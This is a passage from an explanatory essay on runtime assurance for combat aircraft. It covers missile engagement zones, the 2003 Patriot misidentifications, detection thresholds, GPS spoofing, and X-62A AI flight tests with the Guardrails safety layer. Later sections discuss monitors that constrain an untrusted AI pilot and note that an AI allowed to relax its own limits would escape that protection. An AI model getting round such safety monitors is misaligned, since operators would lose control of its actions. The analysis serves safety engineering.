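Evasion methods that exploit a missile's guidance rule have the same weakness. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* assumes that the missile follows proportional navigation or a refinement of it. Under proportional navigation, a common rule, the missile turns in proportion to how fast the direction to its target is changing. Knowing the rule may let an aircraft escape from positions where an ideal pursuer would catch it. But new guidance software could remove this advantage without any change to the missile's motor or fins, so limits based on fuel are safer to rely on.

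### A second missile

The calculation for one missile ends when that missile is spent. In the car example, the gap stops shrinking after 20 seconds. By then the car is back where it began to brake, traveling in reverse at 10 m/s. It has survived, but the hazard has kept it from getting any closer. If it tries again, another hazard can do the same.

Avoiding the ground leaves an aircraft in a better position because the terrain doesn't move, but after a missile is spent, its launcher remains and may have more. If the launcher is another fighter, it can follow the retreating aircraft and fire again from a new position. The escape must then be recalculated with whatever speed and height the aircraft has left. For missile avoidance, the backup set therefore contains only states in which the missile is spent and nobody within range can launch another. The enemy partly controls whether the aircraft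 ever reaches one of these states.

Several launchers at once cause a different problem. If an aircraft that holds its course is outside every launcher's engagement zone, the same steady flight protects it from all of them. An aircraft that has to turn away may be able to escape each launcher alone but not all of them together. Suppose it is midway between two of the invented missile's launchers, which stand 70 kilometers apart. At 35 kilometers from each, it has enough room to turn and escape from either one alone, but flying away from one brings it closer to the other. Even if it could turn instantly and left at right angles to the line between them, it would be only 37 kilometers from both launchers when the missiles reached their maximum range of 40, so no course takes it out of reach of both.

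A monitor that checked the launchers one at a time would wrongly report that the aircraft was safe. It has to check them together, which adds variables to a calculation that was already too large.

### How much flying the guarantee allows

Staying out of the zone adds little flight time if the aircraft only has to get past the launcher. Von Moll and Weintraub planned a route around one missile site, using a zone that changed shape with the aircraft's heading. The route took 13 percent less time than one around a circle drawn at the missile's greatest possible reach. It took only about 4 percent more time than one around the smallest circle they tried, which is safe only for an aircraft flying directly away.

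Enforcing the guarantee restricts the aircraft much more if it has to attack the site. If its weapon reaches 30 kilometers, the aircraft has to fly closer than 32 kilometers, the minimum distance at which it could still turn and escape. A monitor that enforced the guarantee would turn it back every time, two kilometers before it could fire. Auto GCAS's designers ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and by that standard this monitor would fail even if it never let a missile hit the aircraft.

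Many missions require flying within reach of enemy weapons, and commanders accept the risk because they think the target is worth it. In earlier work, Von Moll and Weintraub allowed for this by letting an aircraft cut through part of an engagement zone to save time or arrive on schedule. Inside the zone, the aircraft has no guarantee of safety, and its survival depends on whether the enemy fires and how well the pilot responds.

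## An opponent that hides and deceives

An engagement zone shows how far an aircraft must stay from a missile launcher, but planners can draw the zone only if they know where the launcher is. Unlike a mountain, a launcher can move after someone has mapped it. Its crew can also camouflage it and keep its radar off until they are ready to fire.

Suppose a satellite photographed a launcher two hours ago and the launcher can drive at 40 km/h. It could now be up to 80 kilometers from where it was photographed. The hypothetical missile from the earlier example could hit an approaching aircraft from 52 kilometers, so a pilot who assumed the worst would have to stay at least 132 kilometers from that spot. This closes off more than six times the area of the original zone, and the area keeps growing until somebody finds the launcher again.

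The formal condition for safety becomes harder to meet in the same way. The monitor no longer has a single starting state x to test. It has a set X of possible states that all fit its sensor readings, and a recovery is safe only if it works from every one of them:

$$\phi(t;x,b)\in C\ \text{ for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T,\quad\text{and}\quad \phi(T;x,b)\in B,\quad\text{for every } x\in X \text{ and every allowed } b.$$

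Against terrain, the states in X normally differ only by small navigation errors, which a buffer can cover. But if a launcher could be behind any of a dozen hills, there may be no single recovery that works for every possible position.

The monitor also has to determine whose aircraft or missile it has detected, what type it is and what its operator intends. The type determines which speed and range limits apply. Intent is the hardest to establish because no sensor measures it, and an attacker, an escort and a pilot flying home can all fly the same course at the same speed. Auto GCAS doesn't need this kind of information because the danger from terrain doesn't depend on who owns it.

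### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents during the invasion of Iraq show how these inferences can fail even without enemy deception. Both involved Patriot, a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at incoming missiles and aircraft. Its computer, like a runtime assurance monitor, uses sensor data to decide whether a threat exists, although Patriot isn't a runtime assurance system.

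Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense, killing both men aboard.

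The inquiry found that the computer's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. They also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedures for an aircraft without IFF.

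The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and did not have a full picture of the air traffic around them. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

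US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the IFF failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British investigators agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted those rules among the causes.

On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which also labeled it a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading toward it. Each report seemed to confirm the others, and the operators became "increasingly confident" they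 were all tracking one hostile missile. The command center ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain why an aircraft had looked like a much faster missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the whole war. It judged the defense against missiles a substantial success because Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But it found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone" because air defense systems shared so little information. It also described a third accident, in which a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

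The board also criticized Patriot's largely automatic operation, which it considered suitable for heavy missile attacks but not for a war with about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. It recommended giving operators more control. That should help when many friendly aircraft are flying, but the operators' checks take time, and an enemy can choose to attack with many missiles at once.

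Misidentification remains a problem. In December 2024, a US Navy cruiser shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting, as The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports. On March 2, 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian air attacks, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine they suspected that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. If they are right, a human pilot in another fighter made the mistake, which would suggest that misidentification is not just a problem with Patriot's software.

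### Where to set the threshold

The 2003 figures show why even a very reliable classifier can make serious mistakes. Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, or about once for every 20,000 coalition flights. But they engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were mistakes. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure had many chances to occur.

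A monitor that protected an aircraft from missiles would face similar odds. Suppose a fleet flies 41,000 missions and the enemy fires a missile during nine of them. The monitor gives each flight a danger score and starts an automatic escape if the score exceeds a threshold. The scores average 0 on flights without a missile and 4 on flights with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. These scores are invented, but they describe a fairly good sensor.

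| Threshold | Unnecessary escapes | Missiles detected, out of 9 | Share of escapes that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 933 | 8.8 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 55 | 7.6 | 12% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 78% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If p is the proportion of flights with a missile, h the chance of detecting one and f the chance of a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{missile}\mid\text{escape})=\frac{ph}{ph+(1-p)f}.$$

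Missiles are rare (p is only about 1 in 4,600), so false alarms outnumber correct ones unless the false-alarm rate f is tiny. Raising the threshold reduces f, but it also reduces the detection rate h. At a threshold of 4, nearly all the false alarms are gone, but the monitor misses half the missiles.

Engineers face this tradeoff even without an enemy. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) found in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* that the nuisance-prone version for small private aircraft prevented 98.5 percent of the crashes in over 60,000 simulated situations.

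An enemy can exploit both the low and the high thresholds in the table. With a low threshold, the enemy can make a harmless object look dangerous, which triggers the backup controller and turns the aircraft away from its attack. With a high threshold, the enemy can hide a real attack among ordinary readings. At a threshold of 3, the monitor misses 16 percent of missiles when their average score is 4, but 50 percent if the enemy can lower that average to 3.

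If the enemy's decoys produce the same scores as missiles, no threshold can separate them. With a threshold of 3, 84 percent of decoys trigger an escape. Raising the threshold to 5 cuts that to 16 percent, but the system then misses 84 percent of missiles. Enough false alarms may also lead pilots to switch the system off, as F-16 pilots did with the early terrain warnings, and the enemy then doesn't need to hide the real attack from it.

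### Random errors and chosen errors

Engineers can measure random sensor error by testing. If a sensor typically misjudges distance by 10 meters, thousands of trials will reveal this, and the engineers can choose a buffer to match. Testing can also measure rare faults: a sensor that fails in one of every 10,000 test encounters will fail about that often in service, provided the tests resemble real encounters.

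An enemy can make a system fail far more often in service than it did in testing. Suppose the system fails only when an object approaches from one unusual angle. In testing, and against hazards that arrive by chance, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Against an enemy who has discovered the angle, it could be close to 100 percent. The test results were correct, but they were an average over many conditions, and the enemy can choose the one that causes failure.

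A sensor's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against deception. Engineers need to know the largest error an enemy could cause without being detected, which depends on the enemy's equipment and knowledge as well as on the sensor. Auto GCAS's integrity checks test for signs of broken equipment, which an enemy has good reason to avoid producing.

According to the NBAA, an American association for business aviation, a false GPS signal that closely imitates the real one is harder to detect but also harder to produce. Security measures can therefore be worthwhile even if a sufficiently capable enemy could defeat them. But engineers then have an estimate of how difficult an attack would be instead of a measured failure rate, and the estimate can become outdated when the enemy buys better equipment.

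The official findings attributed neither of the Patriot shootdowns to Iraqi deception. Faulty equipment, broad criteria and poor communication were enough to cause these errors without an opponent inducing them.

### Terrain protection during a war

Deception can also weaken protection against hitting the ground, because Auto GCAS gets the aircraft's position partly from GPS. Satellite signals are weak, according to a risk assessment by IATA, the airlines' trade association. Jamming blocks them, and spoofing replaces them with false ones.

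Jamming is less dangerous to Auto GCAS than a false position that passes the software's checks. The software can easily detect a missing signal and put the system into standby if the position becomes too uncertain. But if a false position is off by several kilometers, the software compares the recovery with the wrong terrain, and a buffer meant for ordinary navigation errors gives little protection. The system could then pull up unnecessarily or fail to prevent a crash.

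The best public evidence of such effects comes from airliners, whose terrain warning systems also combine satellite positions with a stored map but leave the recovery to the pilots. A workgroup on GPS spoofing, whose 2024 findings appear in a paper hosted by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, considered the damage to these warnings its greatest safety concern. It found that after spoofing, the warnings may not work correctly even once the true signal returns, and feared this put at risk decades of progress in preventing controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). Military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals, which can still be jammed but are much harder to imitate, so these findings probably overstate the danger of spoofing to an F-16.

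Interference has become common near conflicts. IATA recorded 193 percent more incidents in 2025 than in 2023 across regions including Eastern Europe and the Middle East, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Benoit Figuet, a researcher who tracks interference, says it affects around 900 flights a day, KION reported in 2026. The European Union's aviation safety agency counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, when an airliner is close to the ground. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) reports the agency's count along with an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher. These figures measure different things, and none gives a reliable worldwide rate.

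GPS interference hasn't grown steadily everywhere. Latvia recorded 26 cases in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, but 848 in the first ten months of 2026, 27.7 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). Latvia's aviation regulator says flights remain safe because airliners have several ways to navigate. That may well be true of navigation, but a terrain warning system that depends on GPS can still fail while the aircraft's other navigation systems work.

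Pilots who get false terrain warnings face a dilemma like the monitor's. According to GPS Daily's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots*, a manager at a European airline told AFP that the airline asks crews to fly the emergency maneuver at the first warning, even if they can see that it is false. If the warning returns and they have found no danger, they turn it off. The first response lets a false signal control the flight path for a while, and the second removes a layer of protection for the rest of the flight. This advice is sensible for an airliner, whose crew is normally awake and has other instruments, but an unconscious fighter pilot can't make up for a system that is off.

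### Flying without satellites

An inertial navigation system needs no outside signal, so an enemy can't jam it, but its measurement errors add up over time. A good unit typically drifts by about one nautical mile an hour, or 31 meters a minute. At that rate, the error after three minutes is roughly the spacing between points on the F-16's terrain map. After half an hour it is 926 meters, and on a 10-degree slope the height of the ground changes by 163 meters over that distance. That is about 2.5 times the 65 meters that 1.5 seconds allowed in the earlier 10-degree dive.

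During a six-second recovery, however, the same system drifts by only 3 meters. Without GPS, Auto GCAS can therefore still use inertial sensors to predict the aircraft's maneuver, including how much height a pull-up will take. But as the error in its map position grows, it becomes less able to identify the ground ahead.

Terrain matching can correct the drift. TERPROM, a system installed on the F-16 and other combat aircraft, compares radar altimeter readings with stored ground heights and needs no GPS, according to AIN (2010). The software subtracts the height above the ground from the aircraft's altitude to get the height of the ground below. It then searches the map near the estimated position for the part that best fits a series of these heights. Collins Aerospace's *TERPROM® Digital Terrain System*, the maker's own description, says that more than eighteen air forces use it and that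 it also protects against CFIT.

Terrain matching works best over uneven ground, where each valley has a distinctive profile. Over a plain or the sea, many positions fit equally well. The resulting position errors often matter little over flat ground, but they become dangerous if an aircraft drifts off course over the sea and then reaches a mountainous coast. The radar altimeter also sends out a signal that an enemy might detect. Still, for an aircraft flying low over hills, terrain matching can preserve much of what Auto GCAS needs, and an enemy can't alter the terrain to mislead it.

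### What independence requires

Engineers can respond to deception by adding sensors. Suppose each aircraft in the threshold example carries two equally good sensors, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging the two scores cancels some of the random variation. If engineers adjust the threshold to keep unnecessary escapes at 55, the monitor misses 0.4 percent of missiles, compared with 16 percent with one sensor.

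The improvement depends on the errors being unrelated. If half the variation in each score comes from a shared cause, the monitor misses about 5 percent. If the second sensor only repeats the first one's errors, it adds nothing. The two Patriot batteries and the command center that mistook White's jet for a missile had passed their conclusions to one another, and both batteries used the same type of equipment, so their three apparent confirmations were not independent.

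Navigation systems can depend on each other in ways that aren't obvious. Many aircraft use GPS to correct their inertial system, so a false GPS position can corrupt the inertial data that should expose it. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) therefore advises crews to turn off this combined mode, if their aircraft has one, as a precaution against spoofing. Terrain matching doesn't use satellites, but if it uses the same map as the collision software, an error in the map can affect both. Even sensors that measure different things may send their data through the same computer. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews (2026) that Auto GCAS can't act if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed.

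To remain independent when an enemy is trying to deceive them, sensors need to work on different physical principles, use separate reference data and computers, and produce their results before exchanging them. No single enemy action should fool them all. Ordinary testing can't fully establish this independence, because two sensors whose errors are unrelated in peacetime may fail together if an enemy attacks both at once.

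Engineers also have to decide what happens when sensors disagree. If either of two sensors can trigger an escape, an enemy can cause a needless one by fooling either sensor. If both must agree, the enemy can prevent a needed escape by fooling either sensor. A majority vote among three sensors is better because the enemy has to fool two of them.

Conservative assumptions can cover some of the remaining uncertainty, but it isn't always clear which assumption is conservative. Assuming that a hill is higher than the map shows leads at worst to an unnecessary pull-up. Patriot's broad threat criteria were conservative about the danger to the battery, but they contributed to the deaths of two friendly airmen. A monitor that only steers its own aircraft away can use broader threat criteria than one that fires missiles, as long as the escape maneuver is safe.

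## When no single maneuver is safe

A monitor that correctly identifies an incoming missile must still hand control to a backup controller. Auto GCAS uses a single maneuver, a roll and pull-up, which works from nearly every dive because the ground is always below. No maneuver works as reliably against an armed opponent, so the backup controller is the hardest part of the system to adapt to air combat.

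Engineers can add sensors if they doubt the monitor, and they can assume a longer range for an unknown missile. These remedies add expense or reduce the room to fly, but the system still works. But the backup controller has to succeed from every state in which the monitor triggers it and be simple enough to verify, and these demands conflict against an opponent. A simple maneuver is easy to predict, while a controller that picks the right maneuver for each threat has to judge the threat's type, position and intent, which makes it hard to verify.

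### Six responses and how each can fail

Suppose an aircraft detects a possible threat and its backup controller can do one of six things.

| Response | Situation in which it helps | Situation in which it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | The ground is the nearer danger | A ridge was hiding the aircraft from a radar |
| Turn away | The aircraft can still outrun the missile | The new course leads toward a second launcher |
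| Descend behind terrain | A hill can block the radar's view | The aircraft is too low or too fast to pull out of the dive |
| Hold fire | The object may be friendly | The object is an enemy about to shoot |
| Return to base | The aircraft is damaged | The enemy follows it home, or it abandons an aircraft it was escorting |
| Defend automatically | The missile will arrive before a person can react | The object is friendly, or the defense reveals an aircraft the enemy had not detected |

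These failures follow from how radars and missiles work, and only combat records could show how often each occurs.

An enemy can exploit choices that look cautious. Holding fire and returning to base look cautious because, like the car's brakes, they stop whatever the machine was doing. Many drones fly home by themselves when they lose contact with their operators, so an enemy who jams the radio link could send a whole formation home without firing a shot.

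Automatic defense avoids that weakness by acting at once, as some armored vehicles do when they shoot down incoming rockets. An aircraft could release flares, jam the enemy's radar or fire back. Jamming helps if a radar is already tracking the aircraft, but if the enemy hasn't detected it yet, the signal reveals which direction it's in.

A more capable backup controller could choose among the six maneuvers. Auto ACAS already chooses among nine, but its aircraft exchange their plans. Without that exchange, the software would have to predict the opponent's plans, and engineers might find this software nearly as hard to verify as the AI pilot it is supposed to keep safe.

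### What a pull-up gives away

Suppose a launcher's radar stands 20 kilometers from a ridge 300 meters high, and a fighter is flying 150 meters above the ground, 5 kilometers beyond the ridge. The radar's line of sight over the ridge is 375 meters high at the fighter's position, so the fighter is hidden 225 meters below it. If a pull-up leaves the fighter climbing at 10 degrees and 250 m/s, it comes into view after about five seconds.

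The fighter is then 25 kilometers from the launcher. The hypothetical missile from the earlier examples can catch an aircraft that starts 28 kilometers from the launcher and flies directly away, so the fighter can't outrun it. The fighter's best hope is to get back behind the ridge, which means undoing the pull-up.

The aircraft also loses energy in the maneuver. Climbing converts speed into height, which the pilot can convert back later, but a hard pull adds drag, and the aircraft can't recover the energy lost to drag. Suppose that in a 5 g pull at 250 m/s, drag exceeds thrust by 40 percent of the aircraft's weight. The aircraft then loses the energy equivalent of 100 meters of height each second. Over a five-second pull-up, the loss is equivalent to slowing from 250 to about 230 m/s at constant height, which reduces the lift available for the next turn by about 16 percent. If the ground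 was the only threat, the aircraft can regain its speed afterward, but an opponent may attack before it does.

A known maneuver also makes aiming easier. In the one second a cannon shell might take to arrive, an aircraft that could pull 5 g in any direction might end up anywhere in a circle about 49 meters across. A gunner who recognizes the start of a pull-up can aim at one part of that circle.

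Hobbs and Li list an "understandable response" among the design principles that contribute to safety, and give the roll and 5 g pull as their example. But if pilots can easily understand a maneuver, so can an enemy. Engineers could randomize the maneuver, but they would then have to verify every variation, and pilots would no longer know what to expect.

### When the ground and the missile demand opposite actions

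In the fall of 2025, AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, to practice evading simulated missiles. The Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works ran the project, called Have Remy. Pilots told Aerospace America that the programs often rolled the aircraft 180 degrees and pulled, or weaved from side to side. One program turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats and ended in a dive.

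Rolling upside down and pulling is nearly the reverse of a ground recovery. If the aircraft continues until it is level again and heading the other way, the reasoning behind the earlier pull-up formula gives a height loss of

$$\Delta h=\frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n+1}{n-1}\right).$$

At 250 m/s and 5 g, that is about 2,580 meters, nearly six times the 450 meters for a pull-up from a 45-degree dive.

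An aircraft can break off this maneuver early, but at low altitude the two systems still conflict. Suppose it starts 900 meters above the ground. By the time it is diving at 45 degrees, it has lost about 320 meters and has 580 left, but it needs 627 to pull out. Auto GCAS would step in before the dive got that steep. It would roll the aircraft upright and pull it back toward the height it was trying to leave, perhaps with the missile a few seconds away.

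Auto ICAS, the combined system for ground and air collisions, gives priority to avoiding the ground. That priority is usually right against missiles too, because a missile may miss. But the terrain buffer makes Auto GCAS intervene slightly before a crash is unavoidable. Suppose that evading for another half second carries a 1 percent risk of hitting the ground but cuts the missile's chance of a hit from 50 to 20 percent. The aircraft is lost in about 21 percent of cases if it keeps evading and in 50 percent if it pulls up at once. Once the buffer is used up, continuing to evade makes a crash certain, so pulling up is better whatever the missile does. A ground-avoidance monitor can't compare these risks because it has no information about the missile.

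As with two missile launchers, checking the hazards separately can give false assurance. A pull-up might clear the ground and a dive might evade the missile, but the aircraft can't do both at once. To combine the guarantees, engineers need a single maneuver that passes both checks.

Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares Have Remy to Auto GCAS. Both take over from a pilot who may be unable to respond, but they have opposite roles in runtime assurance. The evading program in Have Remy, unlike the Auto GCAS pull-up, was the unverified part, and the crew took over if it exceeded the safety limits.

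Engineers trained the programs on simplified, randomized missile scenarios, hoping that real conditions would fall within the range of the simulated ones. The participants told Aerospace America that the project tested whether the programs flew in reality as they had in simulation. They also said that in some scenarios no maneuver could have evaded the missile. Such a program might save many aircraft, but it can't yet serve as a backup controller because no one has shown which states it succeeds from.

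### The missing backup set

Hobbs and colleagues call backup sets "seeds" of safety. One of their examples is a circle that the aircraft flies repeatedly, but this makes the aircraft a predictable target for an opponent.

If the opponent has missiles left and can eventually force its way into a position from which one is sure to hit, no state stays safe indefinitely. The backup set B is then empty, so no recovery can end there, however well it evades the current missile.

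Some states outside the opponent's reach stay safe, such as those deep in well-defended friendly territory. But a monitor could rely on them only by keeping the aircraft where it can always get back to them. As the earlier example showed, this can prevent the aircraft from ever getting close enough to a missile site to attack it.

If engineers drop the requirement that B stay safe, they can still offer a guarantee for a limited time, and Hobbs and colleagues cite earlier work that does this. For example, an aircraft that can escape the hypothetical missile has a guarantee for the 48 seconds the missile can fly. After that it needs a new guarantee, and the opponent has had 48 seconds to prepare. If each escape leaves the aircraft able to escape the next missile 95 percent of the time, its chance of getting through ten such steps is only about 60 percent.

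Engineers can also leave the opponent out of the constraint set and guarantee safety only from other hazards, such as the ground, the edge of the test range and excessive g. This restores the backup set, because none of these hazards pursues the aircraft. Flight tests of AI in air combat have mostly used this approach.

### The X-62A dogfights

AI programs first flew the X-62A in December 2022. They fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, with a safety pilot on board who could take control, according to DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the programs also stayed within real airspace boundaries. The flights were partly for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, which in September 2023 staged the first dogfights between an AI-flown F-16 and a human-piloted one. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace*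 (2024) says the tests continued in 2024.

The programs had earlier won five out of five simulated dogfights against human pilots (Defense News, 2024). But those simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The team added such rules before the live flights, so the simulated victories are weak evidence of how well the programs could fight within real limits.

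The X-62A already had a runtime assurance system dating from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental program, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said every flight was "low risk", by which he meant no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

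The team started the dogfights with the X-62A defending and gradually let it attack. It often came within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft. DARPA's program manager, Ryan Hefron, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots never had to take control from the AI during the 21 preparatory flights. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because even if those flights were typical, the record would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a takeover rate as high as about one in eight flights.

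Hefron would not say who won the dogfights because the results are classified, so the public evidence concerns safety. Breaking Defense (2024) reports a claim in a DARPA video that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. That is an achievement at such close range, although the other pilot was also trying to avoid a collision.

The safety trips also rely on conditions that would not exist in combat. A stabilized aircraft is safe on a test range because the exercise stops, but in combat it would be flying steadily in front of an enemy. A drone also has no safety pilot on board to take over.

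### From the X-62A to combat drones

Later tests have brought the X-62A closer to combat conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the aircraft did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. The first criticism is now partly out of date. In tests that ended in April 2026, the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* adds that the AI locked onto the target itself, whereas people had done this in the earlier dogfights. But the T-38 was part of a planned test, not an enemy trying to deceive the sensor or shoot back.

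The Air Force plans to use such autonomy in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that take orders from pilots in crewed fighters. It awarded production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October, an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to Anduril's YFQ-44A, whose software worked out the maneuvers and performed simulated combat tasks. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 2026) reports that General Atomics' YFQ-42A has since fired a real air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay. The target was virtual, so the test could not show how the drone would cope with return fire.

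### Fourteen tests of Guardrails

Guardrails is the best-documented safety layer for this kind of aircraft. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. They tested it on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft while Guardrails enforced limits on g, altitude and area, alone and in combination.

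Guardrails blends the pilot's command with that of a backup controller instead of switching between them. Let h be the smallest safety margin that the aircraft would have during a simulated backup maneuver. The command that reaches the aircraft is

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta h}\ \text{ for } h\ge 0,$$

where β sets how abruptly the backup controller takes over. When βh is 3, the backup controller contributes 5 percent of the command. When βh is 0.69, it contributes half. At the boundary of the safe set, h is zero and the backup controller has full control, so no command from the pilot can push the aircraft across.

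The backup maneuver is a level 180-degree turn. It satisfies all the position limits at once, because turning takes the aircraft away from the boundary of the permitted area and constant altitude keeps it between the floor and the ceiling. Guardrails enforces the g limits by capping the command. It avoids conflict between separate safe sets because the designers chose limits that one maneuver can satisfy.

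In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. In another, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll toward the forbidden area, and Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to the area's edge. A third run lasted ten minutes and included several attempts to break the limits on area, altitude and g together. The aircraft stayed within the area and altitude limits every time.

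The g limits held less exactly because the aircraft's controls responded in more complicated ways than the model assumed. The guardrails capped the command at 4 g, but the aircraft briefly exceeded the cap by a fraction of a g. It also bounced gently near the altitude limits as control shifted back and forth. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the pilot less authority near those limits, but they preferred not to.

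The formal guarantee applies to the model, which leaves out wind and treats the aircraft as a point. Guardrails doesn't control airspeed, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The backup turn assumes that the aircraft is upright, so this version wouldn't suit the inverted pulls that the Have Remy programs used to evade missiles. Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding other aircraft to future work.

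### An untrusted controller in a hostile environment

Singletary and colleagues call some of the pilot's commands "adversarial" because the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. These commands are a demanding test of protection against an untrusted controller. Every command had to pass through Guardrails, which could change or replace it. The guarantee doesn't depend on why a command is dangerous, so the result is also relevant to an AI pilot that is faulty or has learned the wrong goal. An AI might still find dangerous commands that a human wouldn't try, particularly at low speeds, where the model is less accurate.

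In the earlier notation, the aircraft's next state depends on its own command u and the opponent's move b. Guardrails can replace u, but nothing aboard the aircraft can replace b. A pilot who spends 25 seconds trying to fly out of the permitted area therefore can't stand in for an opponent who fires at the aircraft inside it.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) is a safety analysis for another planned flight test, in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation behind another. It explicitly requires the system to stay safe even if the neural network behaves unreasonably, but only as long as the lead aircraft's movements are "reasonable". The test plan also scripts some of the scenarios in advance.

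Hobbs and Li consider runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks directly. They note that an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft already recommends how to implement it. On this view, a layer like Guardrails makes combat autonomy certifiable by removing ordinary hazards. The opposing view is that the layer does not address the decisive hazard. James Valpiani, then the Test Pilot School's commandant, lent this some support when he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that air combat is much more complex than avoiding hazards.

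The two views are largely compatible, because they concern different claims. A crewed F-16 is certified as fit to fly, not as able to survive a missile attack. A drone could meet the same standard if its safety layer reliably prevented it from hitting the ground, breaking up or leaving its assigned area. How much the safety layer reduces losses depends on what causes them. Suppose a fleet loses one drone per 1,000 flights to ordinary hazards and, in wartime, another 20 to the enemy. A perfect safety layer would prevent all of the peacetime losses but fewer than 5 percent of the wartime ones.

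The views conflict when an ordinary limit makes an enemy attack more dangerous. At 250 m/s, a level 180-degree turn takes about 9 seconds at 9 g but 21 seconds at the 4 g limit from the Guardrails tests. With the slower turn, the aircraft could escape the hypothetical missile only if the missile were launched from at least about 33 kilometers away, rather than about 30. A boundary on where the aircraft may fly could do more harm if it stopped the aircraft from turning away at all.

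Engineers can set wider limits for combat, and Auto GCAS already lets pilots choose a smaller terrain buffer. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to make that choice. If the AI flying the aircraft can relax the limits whenever it detects a threat, the safety layer no longer protects against the AI's errors. If only a distant operator can relax them, the aircraft may have to wait for permission while a missile approaches, and the enemy may be jamming the link.

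## What the record of saves shows

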